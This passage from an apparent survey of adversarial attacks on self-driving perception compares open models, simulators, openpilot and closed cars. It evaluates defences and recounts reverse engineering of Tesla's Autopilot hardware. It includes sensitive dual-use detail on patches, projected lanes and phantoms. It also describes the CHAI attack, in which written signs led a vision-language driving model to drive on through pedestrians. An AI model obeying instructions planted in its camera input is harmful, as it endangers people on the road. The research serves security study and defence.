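A team with access to a test track could measure this by driving the same car past the same patched sign at 5 and at 30 mph. A patch that works on about one run in ten at the lower speed would be best. If its success in each second is independent of the other seconds, it should work on about two runs in three at the higher speed, and 20 or 30 runs at each speed would be enough to show the difference. If the rate hardly changed, SysHA would need a better model of how one frame depends on the next, but the failures on the parking roof would be more relevant to real roads than the formula now implies.

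## How well do open models and open driving software stand in for closed ones?

SysHA and SysAA use frame-by-frame results from an open model to estimate what a car would display. The estimate is only useful if the open model makes mistakes similar to those of the car's own model, and most research on attacks depends on the same assumption. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception from 2019 to 2025 and found that most tested attacks on recorded data or in simulation. They counted only 15 that included real-world tests, and even fewer that covered different kinds of weather.

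The count is rough because the paper's table lists openpilot and Tesla's Autopilot as simulation tools, although both drive real cars. A real-world test also doesn't have to involve a car sold to the public, since researchers can use a robot or a car they converted themselves.

Khan and colleagues explain that tests on real cars need closed tracks, safety drivers and expensive instrumented vehicles, which most academic labs can't get. They had to use a substitute too. To test an attack on a camera and a laser scanner at once, they pasted pictures of pedestrians into recorded street scenes and added artificial points to the scanner data. They acknowledge that this test shows only what would happen if an attacker could produce such signals. It doesn't account for the filters in car cameras that block most infrared light, for example.

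### Two ways to resemble a car

A substitute may resemble a production car in its camera, size, speed and surroundings but not in its software, or the reverse. For example, a university's converted car has the right size and speed but may run a small research network, while openpilot in a simulator is real product software without a car.

The table is ordered roughly from least to most similar to closed systems. openpilot in a real car comes last because people already drive with it on public roads, which is not true of the software in a typical research vehicle.

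| Substitute | What it shares with a car on sale | What researchers can do with it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single open detector | The task of finding objects in an image | Read scores and gradients, test thousands of images | Tracking, memory, display and control |
| Simulator | The loop from image to movement and back | Repeat an approach exactly, let the car crash | Real light and a real camera, often also radar and emergency braking |
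| Small robot car | A physical camera, motors and delays | Change the software and log every frame | A car's size, speed and sensors |
| Open vision-language driving model | Possibly the design of some newer systems | Ask it many questions and read its answers | The vehicle, and proof that a given car uses such a model |
| Full open stack, such as Apollo or Autoware | Separate perception, planning and control | Follow an error from one module to the next | The manufacturer's settings and usual sensors |
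| Research vehicle | A full-size car on a real road | Alter live sensor data and record internal results | Product software and its training data |
| openpilot in a real car | Software in everyday use, in an ordinary car | Read and change the code, record internal results | The carmaker's own camera and models |

### Detectors and simulators

Single detectors are useful for finding attacks worth trying on a car, as the screening by Morgulis and colleagues showed, but much less useful for predicting which ones will work. In the four-car test, the attack with the best record on open models failed in every run.

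Open models are imperfect stand-ins for closed ones partly because two models can share a weakness but have it to very different degrees. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied models that draw a map of the road edges from six camera images. These models tend to draw the two sides of a road as mirror images, so they may draw a fork as a straight road. The study tested two open models on 100 scenes in which the sides differed. Without any attack, MapTR drew 31 of them as symmetric, and VectorMapNet drew 60.

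Researchers designed two attacks on MapTR and also tested them on VectorMapNet. The first hides a turn, so that the planning software can't find a route through it. It raised the share of scenes with an unreachable destination by 17 percentage points on MapTR and by up to 15 on VectorMapNet. The second makes a turn seem to begin too early, so that the planned path crosses the real road edge. It worked on MapTR but made no significant difference on VectorMapNet, so success on one model did not always carry over to the other.

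Lou and colleagues attribute the two models to the companies Horizon Robotics and Li Auto, so the models may be closer to product software than a purely academic detector is. But the researchers used versions for the public nuScenes dataset, and a company could train the same design on data from very different roads.

Simulators add the car's movement and allow tests too dangerous for public roads. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vehicle with a screen on its back could gradually lead a self-driving car to the wrong destination. It succeeded on 34 of 39 routes in the CARLA driving simulator. They report high success rates against two open driving models, SimLingo and TCP, and also tested the attack on a DonkeyCar, a small robot car.

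It is hard to say how the study's results apply to a closed car. In one of its two settings, the attacker has the victim's model or a similar one. Sun and colleagues write that an attacker can obtain the model's weights from the car's make and model, but outsiders usually know nothing more than the make and model of a car on sale. In the other setting, the attacker has no access to the model and relies on transfer, but transfer between open models is weak evidence for transfer to a closed one.

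Khan and colleagues point out that popular simulators, including CARLA, have no built-in way to reproduce many physical attacks realistically. Printed patches are easier to simulate, but to simulate an infrared laser pointed at a camera, the software would have to model the weather, the camera's response to that wavelength and the point at which its sensor saturates.

### Small cars and models that read signs as instructions

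A small robot car has a real camera and real delays, and crashing it costs little. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested attacks on two such cars, a JetRacer and a Yahboom X3, in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*. In both cars, a neural network processes images of the road ahead and outputs a point to steer towards. The team ran ten 13-second trials of each attack, with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. Ten trials take just over two minutes of driving, which is less time than a single run of the four-car test took, including its sign changes.

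The researchers could also log every frame and see how each attack worked. One attack used the car's own computer to repeatedly calculate new disturbances for the camera image. It changed the steering, but it also increased the processing time per image by 3,360% and cut the frame rate by 68.5%, so part of its effect may have come from overloading a small computer. This overhead was 27% lower on the Yahboom, which has a faster processor, so a car with better hardware might react differently.

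Most of the attacks in the study require control of the car's software or network. The only one an outsider could try on a closed car is projecting false lane lines onto the road. On the study's steering scale, this changed the steering by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.72 when the attacker overwrote the steering command. The false lines barely affected processing time, as expected, because the attack happens outside the computer.

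The results are hard to scale up to a road car. The main measurements come only from the Yahboom, which has special wheels that let it move sideways. The robots drove at only 1 to 2 metres per second, and above 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) their normal steering became so unsteady that an attack's effects were harder to see. Tests at these speeds can't show how an attack would work at 30 mph, which is also the main question the slow runs on the parking roof left open.

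Some newer driving software uses vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a model would follow a written sign held up in front of the camera. One model they tested was DriveLM, which answers questions such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead before it chooses an action. In one scene, pedestrians were crossing the road and someone held up a sign saying "Proceed". DriveLM correctly chose to stop, but when the researchers changed the sign's colours and kept the word, it chose to drive on.

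Burbano and colleagues' attack sets both the wording and the appearance of a sign. It succeeded in up to 81.8% of cases on DriveLM and at least 87% on a real robotic vehicle. They also report that the signs can work equally well in scenes they were not designed for.

In the example with the pedestrians, DriveLM ran on GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI. The researchers couldn't see the model's parameters, but they could send it images and read its answers, so it was easier to study than a car with closed software.

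Burbano and colleagues write that simpler perception networks aren't vulnerable to this kind of attack. A sign recognition system that only chooses from a fixed list of signs can't follow a written instruction. The results are therefore relevant to a car only if it uses a language model to make driving decisions, and an outsider usually can't tell whether it does. NVIDIA, which also supplies carmakers, has released a family of open driving models called Alpamayo. These models could be better substitutes for closed ones if NVIDIA documented which parts of their design also run in cars on sale.

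### Research vehicles and full open stacks

Lou and colleagues tested their attacks with their own car on closed roads in an industrial park. In each test, one person operated the car, another watched for traffic while holding a remote emergency brake, and a third handled the equipment. The researchers chose eight places where the two sides of the road differed, such as forks and merges, and used either a bright light or a printed patch at the roadside.

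| Error in the map | No attack | Bright light | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn drawn as a straight road | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Turn drawn too early | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The first attack has a clear effect even in such a small sample. But the car only collected images on a real road, and the team then fed them to MapTR. The results show errors in the model's maps, but the car didn't drive by those maps, so it remains unclear whether it would have missed the turn.

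Because the model was open, Lou and colleagues could look for the cause of the error. Only about a quarter of the training scenes, 2,471 of 10,305, had asymmetric roads, whose two sides differ. The model was also more confident when it wrongly drew such a road as symmetric than when it drew an asymmetric one. Retraining on more scenes with asymmetric roads reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them, and the reduction supports this explanation.

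The researchers tested no commercial systems, but they argue that such systems probably have the same weakness, because straight and symmetric roads are the most common everywhere and planning software rarely checks the map it receives. The first reason is plausible but not compelling, because a manufacturer can add more forks to its training data, as the researchers did.

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) let the software drive a converted Volkswagen Passat with five cameras and three laser scanners. They collected 72 types of sensor disturbance from earlier research, including artificial rain, blur and missing pixels. The study is useful here because it applied the same disturbances both to recorded data and to live data in the moving car, although they were not attacks designed to fool a particular model. Researchers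 can add artificial snow to a research vehicle's sensor data on a dry day, but to do the same in a closed car they would need access to its sensor signals.

The live tests were 119 runs at 20 km/h on a public street with parked cars. For the camera-based system, the researchers compared the steering error in the recording with the failure rate on the street. The rank correlation was 0.56, where 1 means that both tests ranked the disturbances in the same order and 0 means that the rankings were unrelated. For the laser-based system, the best correlation between a recorded measure and the failure rate was 0.40.

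For some disturbances, the steering error in the recording was a poor guide to how the car performed on the route. One image filter caused an average steering error of 0.10 in the recording, compared with 2.66 for the worst disturbance, but at full strength it led to a collision near the end of the route. Artificial raindrops caused a larger error of 0.80 in the recording, yet the car finished the route even at their highest setting.

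Lambertenghi and colleagues also report that, for the camera system, the five worst cases in the recording and the five worst on the street did not overlap. The correlation is better evidence than this lack of overlap, because the published outcomes seem to show only one run for each disturbance and strength. Each failure rate could then only be 0% or 100%, so dozens of cases would tie for worst on the street and any choice of five would be arbitrary.

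Although both tests used the same software, recordings predicted only moderately well how the system would drive. They are unlikely to do better for a car with different software. This caution applies most directly to systems like this one, whose camera network is small and was trained on the same street it was tested on.

The laser-based system was Autoware Mini, a compact version of the open driving stack Autoware. The open stack helped to explain a failure. In the recording, one type of random noise left at least 90% of the usual detections intact, but a run on the street ended in a collision after a tenth of the route. The researchers could watch the software's list of vehicles during real runs, which an outsider could not do with a closed car. They saw vehicles disappear from the list for a moment and then reappear, and they suspect that this disrupted the planning module.

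Autoware Mini is a poor match for most cars on sale because it relies on laser scanners and a detailed map prepared in advance. Open driving systems also differ from one another. In the 2023 simulation by Wang and colleagues, switching from Apollo's tracker settings to Autoware's more than doubled the success rate of one stop-sign attack. A closed car's settings could lie between these two or well outside them.

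### openpilot

openpilot avoids some of these problems because it is a driver-assistance product. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, describe it as the only open-source Level 2 system in production. They report that it supports more than 250 car models and has over 10,000 active users, figures that date from about early 2025. The driver connects comma.ai's device to the car, and the software takes over the steering and the following distance.

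*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), by Sato, Shen and colleagues, is an early example of security research on openpilot. It presents the Dirty Road Patch, which looks like a dirty road repair but has a dirt pattern that makes the software misjudge the lane and steer the car out of it. To keep the test fair, the researchers left any lane lines under the patch unchanged and kept the dirt no brighter than the lines. Nguyen and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the car leaves its lane within a driver's reaction time.

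Designing the dirty patch involves calculating how each part of its pattern affects the steering. This requires white-box access, which openpilot provides but closed cars don't. Researchers used simpler methods on closed cars. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes how one team led a Tesla Model S into the next lane with a few small stickers on a road without lane markings, and how another did so at night with lane lines projected from a drone. The paper rates false lines as less effective than the dirty patch, but more worrying because they are easy to make.

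These tests can't show whether openpilot is a good substitute for a Tesla, because each attack was aimed at a different system. The stickers would be easy to try on openpilot. Trying the dirty patch on a Tesla would be harder, because the researchers would have to design it on openpilot and hope it transfers.

Zhou and colleagues' attack on adaptive cruise control slightly alters the live camera images so that openpilot misjudges the vehicle in front and accelerates towards it. Unlike a patch by the road, this attack normally requires malicious software in the car or access to its internal network. The researchers installed the malicious software through a manipulated software update.

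The researchers combined openpilot with the CARLA simulator. The standard version of this combination has no emergency braking or collision warning. It also has no radar, which openpilot uses alongside the camera in cars that have it. The researchers added the two safety functions, following international standards, and a simulated driver who could step in.

Without the safety functions and the driver, the attack caused a hazard in every run of four risky driving situations. With them, it still succeeded in 82.6% of cases. Two simpler methods, random changes and a standard optimisation method called APGD, failed completely when the safety functions and the driver were present. Zhou and colleagues report that without these protections, their own attack was only 1.9 times as successful as APGD, which implies a success rate of about 53% for APGD. Leaving out these protections would therefore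 greatly overstate the threat from APGD.

The 82.6% figure has the opposite weakness. It depends on how early the simulated brakes react and how attentive the simulated driver is, and a carmaker may have chosen different values. openpilot's code doesn't contain the missing information, which concerns the rest of the car.

Zhou and colleagues also mention that openpilot beat 17 production systems in an overall Consumer Reports ranking. This shows that it drives well, but two systems that are equally good on ordinary roads can still fail in different situations. Openpilot also can't stand in for functions it lacks. The predictions that Zhou and colleagues name include lane lines and vehicles ahead but not traffic signs, so it is probably a poor substitute for the sign displays in the four-car test.

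### How to check a substitute against closed cars

The direct way to validate a substitute is to try the same attacks on it and on several closed cars, then compare the results for each car. Wang and colleagues did part of this in the four-car test by trying the same attacks on open models and production cars. The agreement was poor, but the attacks succeeded on the cars in only two of 30 combinations of car, sign and patch, which is too few to tell which open model came closest to which car.

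Simple agreement is a bad measure of how well a substitute works. A substitute that always predicts that the attack will fail would have been right in 28 of the 30 combinations (93%), but would have missed the only two weaknesses the test found. One closed car's results don't perfectly predict another's either. C1 and C2 reacted the same way to four of the six stop-sign patches, but differed on the two that exposed a weakness.

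A better test would use 20 altered signs, about half of which fool the car. If a substitute correctly predicted 15 or more of the results, luck would be an unconvincing explanation, since coin tosses would do as well only about 2% of the time. Three runs per sign would take about three hours at the pace of the four-car test, so one clear afternoon might be enough for each car, though finding ten signs that fool it would take longer. The team could include false signs, which worked well on two production cars, and ordinary signs with tape or faded paint.

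Researchers should also compare results for the most harmful attacks separately, because an attacker will choose those. A substitute might rank most attacks correctly and still miss the one that keeps the car from detecting a stop sign. Even a good result would hold only for the tested function, car model and software version.

Researchers could compare openpilot with a closed system in a single car, because many cars that support openpilot also have the manufacturer's own adaptive cruise control. On a test track, they could follow the same vehicle with the same altered picture on its back and switch between the two systems from run to run. The body, brakes and road would stay the same, so any difference in reaction would have to come from the software or its sensors. The test would also show whether openpilot's mistakes in simulation occur on the road.

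Some checks don't need an attack. MapTR and VectorMapNet often drew forks as straight roads under normal conditions, and some cars display the road edges they detect. A team could drive one of these cars past 100 forks and merges and count how often the display shows a straight road instead. If the car made this mistake about as often as the open models, and in the same places, Lou and colleagues would have much better evidence that the weakness they found exists in commercial systems. If the car hardly ever made it, researchers would have good reason not to use those models as substitutes for that car.

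## Can a defence be evaluated on a car that cannot be modified?

If a researcher's car supports openpilot, she can compare it with the carmaker's own system, but she can add a defence only to openpilot. Defences include filters that clean the camera image, programs that raise an alarm when an image looks manipulated, and backup sensors. Most of them work inside the processing chain, which outsiders cannot access in the carmaker's system.

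Installation is the first of five things a sound evaluation needs.

| Requirement | With full access | With a closed car |
|---|---|---|
| Install the defence | Run the same car with and without it | Not possible inside the chain. A tester can change only the scene or what is in front of the camera |
| Attack it adaptively | Redesign the attack using the defence's code and scores | Only trial and error against the defences the manufacturer has built in |
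| Count false alarms | Log every alarm over many hours of normal driving | Only for the existing system, by counting wrong icons and needless braking |
| Measure delay | Time the defence on the car's own computer | Only the total time from an event to the car's reaction |
| Check interactions | Switch tracking, memory and emergency braking on and off separately | Partly. The driver may be able to switch off some functions, but not the tracker or the memory |

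Measuring the false-alarm rate takes the longest. If a defence raises no false alarms in 100 hours of normal driving, its true rate could still be as high as about three per 100 hours, at 95% confidence. To show that false alarms occur less than once in 1,000 hours, a team would need about 3,000 hours of driving without one. The team could record the driving with its own camera and run the defence on the recordings later, but the car's camera might produce different images.

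Some proposed defences involve the signs themselves. Nassi and colleagues, who fooled a Mobileye unit with projected signs, suggested three-dimensional signs, a way to authenticate signs, and a shared database in which the car could look them up. An outsider could put up a three-dimensional stop sign and check that a closed car still recognises it. But the car would also have to reject flat signs, and only the manufacturer can make that change. The database would need an internet connection and could be attacked.

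### Why fixed attacks are too easy a test

An adaptive attack is redesigned with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Suppose a defence scores images for the busy texture of adversarial patches and raises an alarm when the score goes above 0.5. Ordinary patches may set it off every time, because their designers tried only to lower the detector's confidence in the stop sign. An attacker who knows the defence can have the software search for a patch that also keeps the alarm score below 0.5. The new patch may hide the sign slightly less well but still work. A test with only the old patches would show a perfect detection rate, even if the new patch easily got past the defence.

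Such a search takes many attempts. On a computer, software can test thousands of versions and record both scores each time. At the pace of the four-car test, 10,000 attempts on a closed car would take about 500 hours, and the only result of each would be an icon or a blank display.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) report that their detector, also called AD², correctly classified all 4,450 test samples in the CARLA simulator, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each. The detector is a small neural network for end-to-end driving models. It compares images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments and decides whether they are normal or show one of three fixed attacks. The first attack blurs the image, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. The second adds coloured strips, as electromagnetic interference can. The third makes small digital changes that cause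 software to detect objects that aren't there.

The training samples came from a different route but contained the same three attacks. Sahu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and leave adaptive attacks and real-world tests to later research. They argue that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which are hard to produce amid background noise. This argument is reasonable for the first two attacks, but the designer of a printed patch has much finer control over the pattern. The paper cites Carlini and Wagner, who bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial images.

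The test also does not rule out frequent false alarms. None of the 1,780 normal samples set off the detector, so at 95% confidence the true false-alarm rate is at most 0.17% per sample. But a car that checks 20 images a second makes 72,000 checks an hour, so a rate of 0.17% would mean about 120 false alarms an hour. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that would take much more data. The samples were a second apart, so they cover at most half an hour of simulated driving. The consequences of a false alarm depend on how the car responds. Sahu and colleagues suggest a safe stop but have not yet built it.

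Their driving tests also show why a defence should be tested over repeated runs. Without any attack, Interfuser, one of the two driving models they tested, drove so cautiously that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. In three of the nine settings with electromagnetic interference, it finished the route without an infraction. The paper gives one score per setting, so this may be chance. If a defence had been running in those settings, readers could have credited it with the better driving.

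### Defences tested outside the car

*Phantom of the ADAS* is an early study that attacked commercial systems but had to test its defence elsewhere. The first version, from January 2020, reports that a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630 PRO treated projected images, or phantoms, as real objects. Depending on the image, the systems braked, steered towards oncoming traffic or showed false road signs. The researchers also built a model that recognises phantoms from their context, surface and reflected light. Given one phantom and one real object, it would rate the phantom as more likely to be fake 99% of the time.

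The later conference version of *Phantom of the ADAS* presents an improved defence called GhostBusters, in which four small neural networks analyse an object's light, context, surface and depth. It detected 99.4% of the phantoms without a false alarm, and the researchers also tested it against adversarial attacks. But they ran it outside the two commercial systems, so their results can't show whether a Tesla with GhostBusters would ignore a projected pedestrian and still brake in time for a real one.

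Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, investigated whether flashing emergency lights could help explain 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They filmed a car with such lights using commercial devices: a 2023 Tesla Model 3, a Level 2 system from an unnamed manufacturer and five dashcams with driver-assistance functions. They then ran open detectors on the recordings.

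In the Tesla recording, the detectors' confidence that they saw a car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. When the lights were on, it repeatedly fell below 0.4, and in one frame to 0.03. Three standard trackers did not make up for the missed detections. In a recording from one dashcam, the confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, as often as the lights flashed. The effect was strongest in the dark.

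The images came from the Tesla's own camera, but the detections came from open models, and Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that Tesla's detector may behave differently.

Their defence, Caracetamol, removes the glare from the image, then passes the image to a copy of the detector retrained on pictures with added emergency lights. They tested it on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles. With the open detector YOLOv3, the average confidence rose from 0.50 to 0.71. Whether this would help a particular car depends on its detector's confidence threshold.

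| Threshold | Detections above it, original YOLOv3 | With glare removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 42% | 94% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 24% | 7% |

The defence appears completely successful at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.8 the modified detector misses more than the original. The full design avoids this by also running the original detector on the untouched image and combining both results, but the published scores and processing times are for the separate parts. On one of the two graphics processors, the original detector takes about 21 milliseconds per image and the defended copy takes 26. Running them one after the other would take 47 milliseconds, which allows about 21 images a second, fewer than the 30 that Feldman and colleagues consider necessary. Running them in parallel would avoid the delay but need more hardware.

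The researchers couldn't measure the delay from removing glare on a carmaker's processor, so they also give it as a percentage. Removing the glare adds about a quarter to YOLOv3's processing time, measured by running 10,000 ordinary driving images through the software. The same images could have shown how often the retrained detector reports vehicles that aren't there, but none of the paper's measures counts false detections.

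The study also tested four existing glare-removal methods. With the open detector Faster R-CNN, even the best method produced an average confidence of 0.59, lower than the 0.63 for untreated images. An image that looks cleaner to a person can evidently be harder for a detector to use, so a defence has to be tested with the detector it protects.

Feldman and colleagues did not attack Caracetamol. They argue that an attacker can't apply adversarial changes to emergency lights. But an attacker could choose the lamps and their flashing pattern, and the team's results vary widely by lamp type. With blue lights, Faster R-CNN lost few detections even at high thresholds, while with red and blue lights its confidence fell below 0.4 in 20% of frames. An adaptive test could search for the pattern that gets past Caracetamol most often.

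### When safeguards interfere with each other

Chen and colleagues had full access to openpilot and could switch safeguards on and off. They ran it in a simulator, where the car drove at 50 mph towards slower vehicles. They changed the perception model's output directly, by amounts that earlier studies had reported for patches, rather than showing the model patches. One attack changed the distance to the vehicle ahead by 10 to 38 metres, another changed the curve the car should follow, and a third combined the two. Without safeguards, every attacked run ended in an accident.

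| Safeguards switched on | Accidents prevented, false distance | False curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking that uses the attacked data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and limits on control commands | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, limits and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |
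| Neural network that takes over the controls | 33% | 40% | 23% |

The effect of the false distance depends most on whether emergency braking has its own sensor. An outsider who doesn't know whether a closed car has one can't use the table to predict how well the car would withstand the false distance.

The neural network's results show why a defence should be tested for other accidents as well as the one the attack is meant to cause. Against the false distance, the network cut the share of runs that ended in a collision with the vehicle ahead from 82.5% to 1.7%. But the share in which the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it rose from 17.5% to 65.8%. This happened even though Chen and colleagues gave the network data that the attack had not altered.

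When both attacks happen together, the driver alone prevents more accidents than the driver with all the other safeguards. Chen and colleagues attribute this to emergency braking overriding the driver, but the limits on control commands, which block very strong acceleration or braking, are a more likely cause. Adding only these limits cuts the driver's success rate from 69% to 38%, and adding emergency braking then raises it to 52%. A run with the driver and emergency braking but no limits would settle the question, but the table doesn't include one.

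The driver's reaction time also has a large effect. Against the false curve, a driver who reacts after one second prevents 77.5% of accidents, compared with 40% for one who takes 3.5 seconds. A defence that warns the driver could therefore look good or bad depending on the reaction time the researchers assume.

Some of the accidents may not be due to the attacks. Openpilot crashed in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, ten of them in the scenario where the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes to a stop. The attacks also used fixed values, so the study doesn't show what an attacker would do if they knew which safeguards were active. Because everything took place in simulation, the percentages can't be applied to a real car.

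### What memory means for a defence

Wang and colleagues showed that spatial memorization makes hiding attacks harder than appearing attacks, so hiding attacks should also be easier to defend against. A defence can stop a hiding attack by making the sign visible to the car in just one segment of the approach, provided the segment is long enough for the car to memorize the sign. To stop an appearing attack, the defence has to work in every segment.

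The difference is large even for a short approach. Suppose the approach has five segments, the car can store a sign in each, and the attack would always succeed without a defence. If the defence works independently in each segment with the same probability, that probability must be 45% to stop 95% of hiding attacks and 99% to stop 95% of appearing attacks.

False alarms partly offset this advantage. A defence against hiding attacks is meant to detect signs that the normal detector misses, so its typical mistake is reporting a sign that isn't there. If it does this for one second in every thousand, and the car stores the sign each time, the driver will see three or four false signs an hour. A defence against appearing attacks makes the opposite mistake, rejecting real signs. If it wrongly rejects a sign in 10% of segments, and the car again has five independent chances to detect it, the car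 would miss the sign completely on only one approach in 100,000.

As with attacks, results in neighbouring segments are not independent, and this dependence would narrow the gap between the two kinds of attack. The prediction also doesn't apply to a car like C1, which showed no such memory.

Nobody appears to have tested this prediction on a car. Wang and colleagues measured only attacks, and the other studies tested their defences on recordings or in simulation.

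An outsider could partly evaluate a defence on a closed car by imitating its effect. A large screen beside the road could show C2 one of the two patched stop signs that fooled it, switch to an unaltered sign for one second, and then switch back. If the stop sign icon stays on until C2 has passed the screen, one second of the unaltered sign was enough. For appearing attacks, the screen could show a false sign for one second and stay blank otherwise, as if a defence had worked the rest of the time. The team would first have to check that the patch still fools C2 when shown on a screen. These tests would show how well a defence needs to work, but not whether any real defence works that well.

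### What practitioners say about cost

Manufacturers can do all five parts of the evaluation, but they have to pay for the defence and deal with its side effects. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 people who test driving systems, 59 of them from research institutes. Of the 100, 54 had done adversarial testing, and 47 of those used defences such as adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked images.

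In the follow-up answers, many practitioners said that adversarial training needs a lot of computing power and can add delays that are often unacceptable in a moving car. The need for computing power is plausible, but whether a defence adds delay depends on the method. A retrained model of the same size should run as fast as before. In the tests by Feldman and colleagues, retraining YOLOv3 added no delay, while removing the glare added five milliseconds per image. Extra filters and alarm programs are therefore more likely than adversarial training to slow the car's reaction.

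Only 19 of the 73 follow-up answers (26%) raised concerns about attacks. Of those 19, 16 (84%) came from academics and three from industry. Liao and colleagues conclude that industry is less concerned, but so few answers are thin evidence. Company staff may also be reluctant to discuss weaknesses in their products, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that people working on confidential systems may be under-represented. Most participants also seem to work on vehicles with more automation than driver assistance, and the budget for sensors and computers in those vehicles may be quite different.

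### Did the update fix it?

Suppose that after a software update, C2 displays both patched stop signs that it used to miss. The manufacturer may have trained the model to resist such patches, installed a new model to improve recognition in rain, lowered the confidence threshold for stop signs, changed the camera's exposure, or added a filter that recognises only these two patches. The driver would see the same icon in every case. The cause matters because a new patch could get past the filter, and the next update could undo an accidental improvement.

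It takes several runs to show that anything changed. A patch might fool the car in all three runs before the update and in none of three afterwards. If the update had no effect, the probability of a split this clear in that direction would be 1 in 20. With five runs each, it falls to 1 in 252. The best comparison would use two cars of the same model on the same afternoon, one with the update and one without, to rule out differences in weather and light.

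To learn how broad the change is, the team could slightly alter the old patches. If the altered versions still fool the car, the manufacturer has fixed very little. If they fail too, the change is probably broader, though it could still be accidental. New patches would be less informative, because most patches in the four-car test failed without any known repair. The team could also try faded and partly covered signs. If the car now recognises more of these, a lower threshold or a generally better model is more likely than a specific defence.

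A manufacturer's statement can help, but an outsider can't easily check it. Mobileye said its newer cameras dealt with the error McAfee had found, and McAfee's own limited test supported this. But a new camera and model could also have removed the weakness by chance.

Feldman and colleagues received even less information when they reported the effect of emergency lights. NHTSA replied that it was aware of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing lights. Tesla said that adversarial changes to the environment were outside its bug bounty program, which rewards people for reporting security flaws. Neither NHTSA nor Tesla mentioned a repair, so a researcher who films the same lights with a newer Tesla wouldn't know which change to look for.

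## What further access do reverse engineering, the law, manufacturers and regulators give?

A researcher who can't tell from the dashboard what an update changed could try to break into the car's computer, or ask the manufacturer or a regulator for data. Security teams have learned a good deal by breaking into several generations of Tesla's computers. Manufacturers and regulators hold far more information, but academics see little of it.

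### What two teams found inside Tesla's computers

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in one Model S with 2018 software. The team fully controlled this computer, so they could read its program files, watch the software run and feed it their own images.

One large neural network handled most of the perception, including finding vehicles and lanes. A small separate network used images from a fisheye camera to detect whether the windscreen was wet. An outside tester would have to guess whether lanes and vehicles share a network, but the answer affects how she should interpret a change after an update. If Tesla retrains a shared network to find vehicles better, lane recognition may change too.

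The team could also read scores that drivers never see. One altered image looked almost the same as the original to a person but raised the rain score from 0.01 to 0.82 and started the wipers. Each attempt took at least a second, so the team could make up to 3,600 an hour, compared with about 20 runs an hour in the four-car test.

For lanes, the team could see the probability the software assigned to each part of the image being a lane line. The marks needed to hide a line from the software were so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. Creating a false lane was much easier. Three small squares added to an image were enough, and stickers on the ground at an intersection led the car towards the oncoming lane.

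Lanes, like signs, were therefore harder to hide than to fake, but Keen Lab suggests a reason other than spatial memorization. It suspects that Tesla trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines, so it recognised a lane even from faint marks. In this situation the car also relied on the camera alone, and no other part of the software rejected a lane that led into oncoming traffic. An outside test could have shown the car going the wrong way, but not that the network had confidently detected a false lane.

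Even this team lacked full white-box access. It couldn't see the training data, so its explanation for the faint marks is still a guess. Parts of the network were in a proprietary compiled form, and the team treated the whole network as a black box whose input and output it could read. It did not guarantee that its description matched Tesla's original design.

Researchers from TU Berlin later broke into a newer Autopilot computer. The abstract of their Chaos Computer Club talk, *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), describes how they gained full control and could extract code and user data. They point out that the protection that keeps competitors from accessing Tesla's models also prevents crash investigators from accessing camera recordings.

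*Glitching AP4*, a later talk by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues on the next generation of the hardware, explains how Tesla protects its neural networks. The car downloads the weights (the values a network has learned in training) in encrypted form and decrypts them only in a protected part of its AI processor. The researchers list the key to these weights among the things they could extract. The weights might give others white-box access to the model, and the talk names adversarial attacks as a possible subject of study. But the slides report no tests of the model itself, so they don't explain why a car misreads a sign.

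Such access rarely lasts, and a description of one software version may be wrong for the next. Keen Lab's method of gaining access worked on Tesla's software version 2018.6.1, but Tesla blocked it in version 2018.24. Tesla also reworked the image processing between the versions that Keen Lab examined, and the main data structure for perception shrank from nearly 900 megabytes to a little over 400.

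Weaknesses in hardware can last longer than those in software, because an update can't replace a chip. The Berlin attack worked in much the same way on two generations of the computer. But the researchers had to take the computer out of its normal environment and modify it, and they measured their success rate on only one chip. Tesla has encrypted the storage in newer computers, and Kühnapfel and colleagues warn that the opportunity for independent analysis is shrinking. None of this work would help anyone get into the driver-assistance computer of a Toyota or a Mazda.

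### Is it legal to look inside?

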